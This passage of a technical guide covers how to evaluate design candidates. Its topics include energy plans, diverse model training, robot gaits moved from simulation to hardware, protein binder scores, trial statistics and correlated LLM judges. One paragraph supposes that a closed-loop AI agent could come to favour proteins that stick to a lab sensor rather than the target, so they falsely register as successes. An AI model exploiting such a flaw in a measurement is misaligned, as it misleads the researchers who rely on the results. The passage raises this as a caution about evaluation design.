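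Trutnevyte then generated 500 near-optimal plans for each of 500 sets of assumptions. The range of their costs included the real system's cost, while the range for the cheapest plans did not. But Trutnevyte had set the cost limit to match the largest gap between the real system and the cheapest plan, so the real system's cost could not have exceeded it. A planner in 1990 would have had to guess the limit. The 10% limit that many studies use would have excluded the real system in every run with a 3.5% discount rate, where the gap was 13% to 23%.

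The study is good evidence that a real energy system can differ substantially from the cheapest plan, but much weaker evidence that planners could have predicted the outcome by sampling near-optimal plans. It also covers only one country, during the privatization of its electricity industry. Trutnevyte recommends using near-optimal plans to estimate the highest and lowest plausible amounts of each technology, since one of them would match the future only by luck.

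### Models that agree on the training data

Designers can also look for variety among learned models. Training again with a different random seed may not be enough, because the new model can rely on the same features as the old one. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) instead train several models together and penalize them for relying on the same features.

The penalty uses each model's input gradient, a list of how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

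(g₁ · g₂)² / ((g₁ · g₁)(g₂ · g₂)).

The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. Suppose an image had only two features, an object's shape and its background. A model that responds only to shape has the gradient (1, 0), and one that responds only to background has (0, 1), so the penalty is 0. If the second model responded equally to both, its gradient would be (1, 1) and the penalty would be 0.5.

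This penalty alone works poorly because the models can satisfy it by responding to different isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to learn how real images vary, and add a second penalty that favours sensitivity to those variations.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures indicated the correct label in training, but only one did in each test. The table shows the accuracy of the best of eight models on each test.

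| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50% | About 50% | 50% |
| Both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained directly for each test | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training produced models that used only the digit, so they did no better than guessing on the other tests. The penalties made the models learn from all four pictures. But choosing the best model for each test requires labels from that test, which a designer may not have.

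The same difficulty arose with images of possible tumours. The best of 12 varied models reached 81.6% accuracy on images from new hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The model that did best on one group of new hospitals was usually not the best on another. However, accuracy on a labelled 1% of the test hospitals' images, fewer than 1,000, almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest.

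*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents DivDis, a method that trains models to agree on the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data from the setting where the chosen model will be used. The designer then labels a few of the examples on which the models disagree and keeps the model that does best on them. These examples play the same role as inputs that distinguish two programs.

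Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and disagree on 10% of examples, and the better model is right on 80% of those. The better model is then 6 percentage points more accurate overall. With 20 labels on examples where the models disagree, it will score higher more than 99% of the time. With 20 labels on random examples, it will score higher only 68% of the time, because the models disagree on only about two of them. The designer still needs some labels on random examples to measure overall accuracy, since the models may both be wrong on examples where they agree.

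### What variety costs

A search that collects varied candidates uses some of its evaluations on designs that will never be the best. *Robustness for Free* (Daly, Casper and colleagues, 2023) measured this with gaits for a simulated soft robot. The study compared a quality-diversity search with CMA-ES, a standard method that looks for a single best candidate. Each had 2,000 evaluations to find fast gaits on one of six terrains. The quality-diversity search used a grid of 100 cells, with descriptors for how much the robot's body squashed and how much it tipped back and forth.

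CMA-ES found much faster gaits on every terrain than the quality-diversity collections contained. When the researchers moved the gaits to other terrains, the CMA-ES gaits usually slowed down a lot, while the best speeds from the quality-diversity collections fell less and sometimes rose. The main exception was a valley so difficult that even the CMA-ES gaits trained there got faster elsewhere.

This comparison favours the varied collections. The researchers retested every gait in a collection on the new terrain and reported the fastest, but they retested only one gait from CMA-ES, so a collection could have up to 100 attempts. The collections also started out slower, so a smaller drop in speed doesn't necessarily mean that they were faster on the new terrain. A fairer test would give CMA-ES the same number of extra evaluations on that terrain. The result is still useful for a designer who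 can retest a whole collection, but a designer who must choose one gait in advance can't expect the same benefit.

Mouret and Clune found in preliminary experiments that MAP-Elites often produced a better single candidate than ordinary searches. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Variety is most likely to help when a search can reach good candidates only through poor ones, as with gait F, and the soft robot's gaits had only five settings to tune.

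Yao and colleagues studied design problems where the search has a fixed set of past results and cannot run new tests. It learns a model of the score from them and proposes 128 candidates, which then receive a real evaluation. Their method, DynAMO, changes the search's objective to

average predicted score − (β/τ) × D.

Here D measures how much the search's proposals differ from a varied reference collection in which better designs are more common. The setting β controls the strength of this penalty, and τ controls how strongly the reference collection favours high scores.

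With both settings at 1, as in the experiments, the ideal search would propose designs in proportion to exp(2r), where r is a design's score. A design that scores 0.9 would then appear 82% as often as one that scores 1.0, whereas a search that maximizes only the average score would never propose it. This calculation assumes accurate scores and ignores a second part of DynAMO, which discourages designs too unlike the past data.

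The researchers tried DynAMO with six search algorithms on six problems, including DNA sequences, molecules, superconductors and a four-legged robot. It gave the most varied designs with every algorithm, and on average its best design matched or beat the other methods' best with five of the six algorithms. With gradient ascent, a simple search that tends to stay in one region, the best design's average improvement over the past data rose from 6.8 to 14.2 points. With a Bayesian search that already explored widely, it rose only from 18.7 to 20.7. Some of these gains came from the second part of DynAMO.

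DynAMO is a good choice for a laboratory that can test all 128 candidates, but its median design was less competitive, so it is less suitable for a laboratory that can test only two or three picked at random.

### Differences nobody thought to measure

The main weakness of these methods is that descriptors capture only the differences someone decided to measure. A grid based on squashing and tipping can't distinguish a gait that overheats the motor from one that doesn't. If overheating makes a gait 1% faster, MAP-Elites will replace the sound gait with the flawed one whenever both fall in the same cell. With enough searching, this could happen in every cell, leaving an otherwise varied collection with the same flaw throughout. Keeping several candidates with nearly equal scores in each cell reduces this risk, but it doesn't help with flaws that raise the score by a lot.

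Varied behaviour can also come from very similar designs. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) argues that the best candidates from different cells are likely to have much in common and to lie in a small part of the design space. This helps the search because combining or changing good designs is then more likely to produce another good one. But it means a designer should compare the designs themselves as well as their behaviour.

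Asking the people affected can reveal missing descriptors. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about a future energy supply for a German university. Their answers led to 11 measures, including the number of truck deliveries, the space needed on campus and the difficulty of getting permits. The researchers then generated 691 near-optimal plans by increasing and decreasing the technologies that contributed most to these measures. The method can steer only measures made up of contributions from individual technologies, so the others can be assessed only after the plans are generated.

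Designers can also have a neural network learn the descriptors. For example, an autoencoder compresses a recording of each candidate's behaviour into a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the recording from them. Used as descriptors, those numbers may capture differences that nobody had named. But the network preserves the largest variations in the recording, which may not be the most important ones. It could discard a small tremor that would eventually crack a joint. The descriptors also can't capture anything the recording leaves out, so if the simulator doesn't model heat, they won't reveal an overheating motor.

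The models trained by Teney and colleagues have a similar limit. They can discover useful features that nobody has labelled, but the unlabelled images determine which kinds of variation the method looks for.

### Inspecting the sample

People can notice flaws that no descriptor measures, but they can't examine thousands of candidates. A simple approach is to inspect one from each cell. If there are too many cells, the designer can instead start with one candidate and repeatedly add the one that differs most from those already chosen. Trutnevyte used a method like this to pick nine plans for closer study. Such methods tend to select extreme candidates, so the designer should add a few at random from the middle.

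Kchaou and colleagues summarized about a million near-optimal plans by grouping similar ones with a clustering algorithm. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts plans with a short series of questions, such as whether wind capacity is above a certain level. For three of the chemicals that could carry the hydrogen, this gave three main types of plan: mostly wind, mostly solar with a lot of storage, and a mixture. An inspector could examine several examples of each type. The summary uses only the variables in the model, so the inspector should also look for differences within each type.

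The share of cells that pass inspection can differ from the share of candidates that are sound. In the earlier example of 1,000 tied candidates, suppose the idea with 910 versions is flawed and the other nine are sound. Inspecting one version of each idea would find 90% of the ideas sound, even though only 9% of the candidates are. To estimate the share of sound candidates, the designer has to weight each result by the number of candidates in its cell. MAP-Elites discards most candidates, so the search would have to record how many fell in each cell.

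Inspectors should not see the scores, because a high score may make them more willing to excuse a fault. The designer can shuffle the candidates and hide their ranks. As with an automatic evaluator, the designer can also estimate the inspectors' false pass rate by mixing in candidates known to be flawed, though the estimate will be rough if there are few flawed candidates.

Each inspector should write down a decision and the reasons for it before seeing the scores or discussing the candidate with anyone. "The back foot drags when the robot turns" is more useful than "looks unstable", because the designer can measure how far the foot drags. That measurement can become an automatic test if dragging is always a fault, or a new descriptor if it matters only on some surfaces.

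Inspecting a second candidate from some cells also helps. If one candidate in a cell is sound and the other is flawed, the descriptors don't capture an important difference, and the inspectors' notes may show what to measure in the next search.

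## Choosing what to try in the physical world

Inspecting a candidate takes only someone's attention, but a physical trial can take weeks in a laboratory or break a robot, so designers can usually test only a few candidates. They can choose the highest scorers, a varied set, or the candidates whose results would reveal most about the evaluator's errors.

Suppose a simulator rates 250 gaits for a legged robot. The fastest 200 slide the robot's feet along the floor, and the other 50, which are slightly slower, lift them. If the designer tries the top ten and the simulator is wrong about sliding, all ten will probably fail. Trying five of each would produce a usable gait if either group works. A more efficient plan is to try one sliding gait and compare the robot's real path with the simulated one. If the two match, the designer can use the other nine trials on the fastest sliding gaits, and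 if not, on gaits that lift the feet.

This plan assumes that gaits in a group succeed or fail together. It also needs enough later trials to use the result. Early in a search, one result can redirect thousands of later evaluations. When only one trial remains, its result can't guide any others, so the designer should try the candidate they expect to use.

### Learning where the simulator is accurate

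Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which uses a few physical trials to learn which candidates a simulator models well. Mouret and colleagues describe a test on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers set its gait, and the score was the distance it walked in ten seconds. An ordinary search in simulation, repeated ten times, produced gaits that covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot. The real distances also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, compared with 55 mm in simulation.

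Because the gait had only two settings, the team could map this reality gap directly. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator had four main groups of good gaits, but the robot seemed to have only one. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly, and unstable gaits magnified its small errors. However, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as gaits tuned by hand.

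A search can therefore get good results from a flawed simulator if it avoids the gaits that the simulator gets wrong. The approach has six steps:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in the simulator.
2. Every 20 generations, run one gait on the robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population.
3. Measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
4. Use the measurements so far to predict this mismatch for untried gaits. The prediction relies on three features of the simulated walk: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
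5. Continue the search with two objectives, a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.
6. After 200 generations, discard gaits whose predicted mismatch is above a chosen limit, and pick the one with the longest simulated distance from the rest.

This method predicts the mismatch between simulation and reality, whereas a multi-fidelity model predicts the real score. Mouret and colleagues argue that the mismatch is easier to learn. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A simple limit on the body's height would identify these gaits, but predicting how far the real robot would walk requires something close to a second simulator.

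Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, report that the resulting gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m on the robot, after only 11 physical trials. It beat the four alternatives that Mouret and colleagues tried:

- searching directly on the robot, with 20 trials;
- searching only in simulation;
- searching in simulation and then improving the winner with ten small adjustments on the robot;
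- fitting a statistical model of the real distance to a few trials and searching that model.

The small adjustments significantly improved the simulated winners, but the final gaits were still much worse than those from the transferability approach. The statistical model did better than simulation alone but not significantly better than searching on the robot.

The approach sacrificed peak performance. The chosen gait fell more than a quarter short of the best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm both in the simulator and on the robot. The approach also penalizes any mismatch between simulation and reality, even when a gait walks much farther in reality. The test was easy, with two settings and many good gaits, but Cully and Mouret cite later experiments on two-legged and six-legged robots that needed no more than 25 physical trials.

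### Finding a new gait for a damaged robot

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) chose which gaits to try on a six-legged robot from an archive of varied gaits. Thirty-six settings controlled the robot's gait. A MAP-Elites search in simulation had found the archive's roughly 13,000 gaits, which differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Building one archive took 40 million simulated evaluations and about two weeks on one computer, but it only has to be done once for each robot design.

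The researchers then damaged the robot. It had no information about what was broken and looked for a new gait as follows:

1. Take each gait's simulated speed as a first prediction, with low confidence.
2. Choose a gait with a high predicted speed, a very uncertain prediction, or some of both.
3. Run it on the robot and measure the speed.
4. Subtract the simulated speed from the measured one. Apply this correction to the gait itself and, more weakly, to other gaits, according to how similar they are.
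5. Stop if a gait's measured speed is more than 90% of the highest speed now predicted for any gait in the archive. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In an invented example, the robot first tries gait P, which should reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.05, so the correction is −0.25. Gait Q uses the legs in nearly the same way as P, while gait R uses them very differently.

| Gait | Simulated speed | Similarity to P | New prediction |
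|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| R | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.195 |

The robot next tries R and measures 0.19. No other gait now has a higher prediction, so the robot stops. It ruled out Q after one failure, without having to try it.

Cully and colleagues tried four kinds of damage: a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg and two missing legs. The robot needed a median of 8 trials, or about a minute, to find a new gait, although one run in twenty took 16 or more trials. The damaged robot walked at only about 0.04 metres per second with a standard hand-designed gait, and at median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 with the new gaits, depending on the damage. Without the archive, ordinary Bayesian optimization over the 36 settings found no working gaits.

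The stopping rule compares a gait with the model's predictions, not with the best gait possible. If the archive contains nothing suited to the damage, or one failure wrongly lowers the predictions for good gaits, the robot can stop at a mediocre gait.

Some robots can do without a simulator. Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, collected varied gaits directly on a four-legged robot in two hours, using about 600 trials of five seconds each. The gaits were varied enough for the robot to navigate a maze. But the robot had to be able to walk back to a safe area by itself. Without that ability, it left the test zone and runs ended after about 100 trials. This approach suits short trials that need no supervision, so it would be much harder to use where each result takes weeks.

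### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Recent studies measure the reality gap by running the same controllers in simulation and on real robots. Most report the correlation between the two sets of scores. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each controller, this metric takes the largest difference in real-world score between that controller and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the controllers.

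Suppose three controllers succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 5 points. The rank violation is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.3 points. The correlation between real and simulated scores is 0.91, even though the simulated scores are 20 to 30 points too low.

PolaRiS builds its simulations from short videos of real rooms. Jain and colleagues first gave the controllers a little extra training on simulated demonstrations from other scenes to help them handle the simulated images. After this training, performance in simulation had an average correlation of 0.9 with real performance. The correlation with RoboArena, a large benchmark on physical robots, was 0.98. Older simulated benchmarks correlated poorly with real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96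 with RoboArena on 752 real attempts to pick up objects. For opening and closing things, where there were fewer real trials, the correlations were positive but less certain.

A high correlation between simulated and real results on some tasks may not extend to harder ones. *X2Real* (2026) compared one controller's success rates in simulation and in reality across many tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 with three precision tasks included. On one task, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the controller succeeded in 70% of real trials and no simulated ones. A cascade that used this simulator as a gate would have rejected the controller.

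Correlations from a few controllers are also weak evidence. *DREAM* (2026) compared three controllers on two tasks and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, with the controllers ranked correctly both times. Most of the simulated success rates were still 7 to 14 points too low. With only three controllers, scores unrelated to real performance would reach a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time and put the controllers in the right order one time in six.

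These results are far better than the gap that Mouret and colleagues measured in 2013, partly because simulators have improved, but the tests also differed. The 2013 gaits came from a search that maximized its score in the simulator, so it could exploit the simulator's errors. Recent studies mostly test controllers that learned from real demonstrations and so could not exploit those errors. A designer should therefore measure the correlation again on candidates from their own search.

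### Computed scores and real proteins

Protein design has unusually good data on how computed scores compare with physical tests. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Designers generate candidate binders on a computer and use a program such as AlphaFold 3 to predict how each one would fit its target. The program also estimates how reliable each prediction is, and designers use this estimate as the score. A laboratory then makes the highest-scoring candidates and tests whether they bind.

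Physical tests used to be part of the search for candidates. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), researchers generated about 2 million designs for each of four targets and tested about 20,000 per target on yeast cells. With recent methods, testing tens of designs is often enough to find a binder, so choosing them well matters more.

The 2025 meta-analysis *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* compares over 200 computed features on 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. It scores the features by average precision, which measures how close to the top a ranking puts the real binders. For each binder in the list, researchers calculate the share of designs up to and including it that bind, then average these shares. If only the first and third designs bind, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A perfect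 ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of all designs that bind.

The best single score was ipSAE from AlphaFold 3, which measures confidence in how the two proteins fit together. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a widely used older score. Adding physical features, such as how well the two surfaces match in shape, improved the predictions, but accuracy varied by target. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* also found ipSAE the most useful cutoff. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, however, reanalyzed two large design competitions and concludes that scores based on structure and binding strength don't reliably predict which designs will succeed.

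*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) used 3,532 designs from the 2025 dataset, of which 391 (11%) bound. AlphaFold 3's ipSAE had an average precision of 0.55, and combining three newer predictors gave 0.66.

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then used the combined score in a new experiment. Two of the company's Claude models designed proteins for 16 targets and ranked 30 designs for each target in each run. Two outside laboratories tested every design. One target clumped during the tests, which made the results for its 120 designs unusable. Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets.

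The ranking was useful, since 49% of the top-ranked designs across 41 lists bound, compared with 44% of the top five and 28% of all 30. But testing more designs from the top of a list helped less than it would have if each had bound independently, because designs for one target tended to succeed or fail together. With independent binding at a 44% rate, 94% of the lists would have had at least one binder in the top five. Only 27 of the 41 lists (66%) did, and in 20 of those the top design was itself a binder.

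Some of this clustering came from near-copies. For TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, 12 of 150 designs bound, and 8 of those were variants of one underlying structure. A designer with few trials could test one design from each structure first, then use the remaining trials to test variants of any that bind.

The scores were little help in predicting when a whole target would fail. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, and only 3 of 90 bound to BBF-14, an artificial protein. Median scores for these two targets were 0.68 to 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, a growth factor for which 54 of 90 designs bound. Among designs that did bind, the score correlated only weakly (0.16) with how tightly they bound.

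Within each target, the combined score had an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. This understates how useful it was, because the models had already used it to discard weak designs. Seven predictors that the models had not used for ranking did slightly better, at 0.57. A score that guided the search may therefore be less useful for the final choice than one that did not.

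Success rates based only on computed scores are harder to interpret. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProtDBench* that studies use different evaluation protocols, which makes their results hard to compare.

### What laboratory tests cost and what they miss

Laboratory testing of proteins is now fairly cheap. According to *How to Design Antibodies* (Naughton, 2026), a commercial laboratory charges $119 to $215 per design and returns results in a few weeks. At these prices, testing 50 designs costs roughly $6,000 to $11,000, while generating 50,000 designs and picking the best costs about $4,000 in computing.

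Shanehsazzadeh's experiment lets us compare spending on computing with spending on testing. One model was run with a computing budget of about $3,600 per target, and again with $10,000. On the 13 targets common to both sets of runs, it produced 104 binders with the smaller budget and 143 with the larger, a gain of three per target. At Naughton's prices, the extra $6,400 would have paid for at least 30 more tests per target. If one in ten of those designs had bound, the gain would have been about the same. The comparison is only approximate because the model also handled one target at a time in the larger-budget runs.

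A physical test can also be wrong. The two laboratories used different methods and agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. As with software tests, a candidate already known to work is useful for checking the test. For MBP, a known binder bound on the same equipment, so the absence of new binders was probably not due to laboratory error.

For a drug designer, the laboratory tests are another evaluator with limited fidelity. They measured binding, but a drug must also have the right effect in the body, and no one tested these proteins for that.

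### What ten trials can show

The 3/n rule of thumb for random draws overstates the possible failure rate when there are only a few trials. If n independent trials all succeed, the exact 95% limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten successes, this limit is 26%. A controller that fails 26% of the time would pass all ten trials 5% of the time. With one failure in ten trials, the limit rises to 39%.

The same reasoning applies when every attempt fails. None of the 90 attempts at MBP succeeded, but similar designs could still bind up to 3.3% of the time. Even this limit assumes that the 90 results were independent, although some designs shared a structure.

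Comparing two candidates takes more trials than many people expect. If two controllers both succeed 65% of the time and each gets ten trials, their success counts will differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60%, the designer needs about 80 trials of each controller.

Robotics studies usually have far fewer trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, put the typical number at 20 to 40. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 starting positions per task and reported the uncertainty with an exact method. By that method, a controller that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. Some of an apparent gap between simulated and real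 success rates can therefore be chance. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) attributes part of its gap to having only 16 to 27 trials per controller.

Badithela and colleagues combine real trials with simulated ones to get more from a small number. They run the controller under many simulated conditions and pick some of these at random to reproduce on the real robot. The estimate of the real success rate is

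average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the first average covers all the simulated conditions and the second only those with a real trial.

Suppose the controller succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated conditions. The designer physically reproduces 40 of those conditions, in which the controller succeeds in 55% of simulated trials and 70% of real ones. The estimated real success rate is 60 + (70 − 55), or 75%. Adding the 15-point difference corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor.

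A poor simulator can still make the estimate less precise. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ across conditions, the variance of the correction is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of an average of real scores alone. The method therefore helps only if ρ is above 0.5. With a very large number of simulated trials, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the number of real trials needed by 20%. Badithela and colleagues found reductions of 20% to 25% in their experiments, but also give an example where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

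This ρ is for one controller under different conditions. Jain and colleagues found their correlation of 0.9 across different controllers, so it doesn't imply a similar saving. A simulator can rank controllers well without predicting which attempts will fail.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Ten trials on one robot share that robot's worn joints and camera position, so they are less informative than ten trials spread over several robots.

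### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the candidate with the best measured result favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. The simulation optimization bias arises in the same way, but the effect is often larger in physical tests because they have so few trials.

Suppose ten controllers all succeed 70% of the time and the designer tries each one ten times. On average, the highest scorer will succeed in nine of its ten trials, so the designer will expect a success rate of 90% and get 70%. With 100 trials of each, the highest score still averages 77%.

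The winner may still be the best choice, since good candidates are more likely to get high scores. But if some candidates have had fewer trials than others, ranking them by raw success rate favours the least tested, whose scores depend most on luck. A candidate with five successes in five trials is not necessarily better than one with 48 in 50.

If fresh trials of the winner aren't possible, the designer can reduce the bias by moving each score towards the average:

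corrected score = m + (x − m) × t²/(t² + s²).

Here x is the measured score, m is the average of all the scores, t is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, and s is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If true yields vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation, a recipe that measures 74 probably has a true yield of about 67. The formula assumes normal distributions, and t can be hard to estimate from a few candidates.

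Two binders in the protein experiment may have looked better than they were because they were picked for having the best measurements. Scientists measure binding strength as a concentration, and lower values mean tighter binding. The winner of an earlier competition to bind a protein called RBX1 had measured 26 nanomolar, but it measured 45 when the same laboratory tested it again. Claude's tightest RBX1 binder measured 3.9 nanomolar in that laboratory and 7.0 after Shanehsazzadeh combined that result with a reanalysis and the second laboratory's result. Both values got worse, as we would expect from this effect, but the changes are small enough to be ordinary variation between tests.

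Stopping early can have a similar effect. Cully and colleagues' robot stops searching at the first gait measured as fast enough, and a lucky measurement can make it stop. Running the gait again to check would take only a few seconds.

### Keeping some trials for the end

Once a search uses the results of physical trials, those trials are no longer held out. In the transferability approach, they determine which gaits the search rates as transferable to the robot. Close agreement between simulation and reality on these trials would show only that the model fits the data used to build it. The fair test is how far the robot walks with the final gait.

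Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's proteins, describes that experiment as open-loop because the models received no results while designing. The company expects the next step to be a closed loop, in which an AI agent uses the results from each batch to design the next batch of proteins. This should produce better designs, but later designs will also be fitted to one laboratory's method. A protein that sticks to the sensor instead of the target could look like a success, and the agent might then design more like it.

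As precautions in Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, the models fixed their rankings before any tests, and the laboratories received the designs in shuffled order without their ranks. But the models' reading material included results from four of the six public competitions whose entries the experiment compared with Claude's designs. Claude's higher success rates on the targets from those four competitions may therefore be partly due to what earlier entrants had learned.

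A designer should set aside the final trials before the search begins, because they will be tempting to use for one more improvement. The number depends on what the trials have to show. To be 95% confident that a controller fails less than 10% of the time, the designer needs 29 trials without a failure. With a budget of 40, that leaves 11 to guide the search. Using more for the search would weaken the final conclusion.

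The final trials should also differ from the earlier ones in the same ways that real use will. For example, a robot could walk on a new floor, a second robot could run the same controller, or another laboratory could test a protein by a different method.

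## Combining checks on a fixed budget

Every trial set aside for the end leaves less of the budget for earlier checks, so the designer must choose which of those to run. A second check helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses.

### When two checks miss the same flaws

In the invented class of 1,000 tied candidates, the first check leaves 285 sound candidates and 140 flawed ones, so 67% of those left are sound. Suppose a second check is just as strong, passing 20% of flawed candidates and rejecting 5% of sound ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, about 271 sound candidates and 28 flawed ones remain, so 91% are sound. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first check, it passes all 425 and the share stays at 67%.

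Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. The designer can find out where by running both checks on the same known-bad candidates, such as programs with deliberately inserted faults. These are invented results for 200 such candidates.

| | Second check passes | Second check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check passes | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| First check rejects | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

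Each check passes 20% of the bad candidates. If the checks' errors were independent, 8 bad candidates would pass both, but 24 do. The second check therefore passes 60% of the 40 that got through the first. At that rate, 84 of the 140 flawed candidates in the tied class would survive, and the sound share would be 76% instead of 91%.

If both checks have a false pass rate of f, and φ is the correlation between their errors on bad candidates, the second check's false pass rate after the first is

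f + φ(1 − f).

Here φ is 0.5, so the rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, or 60%. Even a correlation of 0.2 would raise the rate from 20% to 36%.

Only the bad candidates that pass the first check matter for this estimate, so the designer can run a cheap first check on a large batch and the expensive one only on those that pass. The batch needs to be large because 24 out of 40 is a rough measurement. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 75%, which puts the final share of sound candidates between 72% and 82%.

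Overlap between false rejections does no harm. If both checks reject the same sound candidates, the second one loses none of the remaining 285.

The same kind of measurement can help a designer choose individual tests. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, run every test on the same set of faulty programs and record which programs pass each test. They group tests with similar records and pick some from each group. Suppose one test catches faulty programs A, B and C, a second catches A and B, and a third catches only D. The second catches more programs than the third, but none that the first misses.

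### Panels of AI judges

Some of the best data on overlap come from language models that judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small open models each choose the better of two responses under two different prompts, making ten judges in all. They compared the choices with trusted labels and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is worth roughly

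n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, so these ten were worth about 3.5. The formula describes how much the panel's average error rate varies, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and pairs of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

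The frontier models shared far fewer errors with the small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent judges can still lower a panel's accuracy if they are wrong too often. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-company panel, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On a second set of questions, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best.

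In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine older models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The questions came from a collection chosen for studying human disagreement, so some have no clear answer. However, a separate test on choosing between responses also gave about two effective votes.

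### Comparing the methods

Different kinds of checks are less likely to miss the same errors than several versions of one check. The table compares the main methods by what they can distinguish and how they usually fail.

| Method | What it can separate | What drives its cost | Typical failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Candidates fitted to the visible tests from those that work more generally | Writing and replacing tests | False passes, after heavy reuse or when the tests share the visible tests' gaps | The winner does worse on freshly written tests |
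| Randomized conditions | Candidates that rely on an accidental setting from those that don't | Number of runs, especially for rare flaws | False passes outside the range, or false rejections when the range is too wide | The winner fails just outside the range, or a known sound candidate fails within it |
| Adversarial search | Candidates with rare failures from more reliable ones | Computing, and confirming that each new test is valid | False rejections by faulty tests | The reference solution fails |
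| Slower, more faithful simulation | Candidates that exploit a simplification from those that don't | Computing time per candidate | False passes where both simulators leave out the same thing | Simulated and physical results differ in a consistent direction |
| Exact checks and proofs | Candidates that differ only on cases that sampling would miss | Computing time, and writing a precise specification | False passes when the specification leaves out a requirement | A known bad candidate satisfies the specification |
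| Varied sampling | Nothing by itself, but it gives later checks different designs to compare | Evaluations of designs that will never be the best | The chosen features miss an important difference | Two candidates from one cell get different results later |
| Physical trials | Candidates that perform differently in the real world | Labour, materials, time and damage | Luck decides the winner because there are few trials | The winner's score falls when someone repeats the trial |

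### What to buy first

A designer could reasonably spend the budget in this order:

1. Set aside the final tests or trials, since the search will otherwise use them up.
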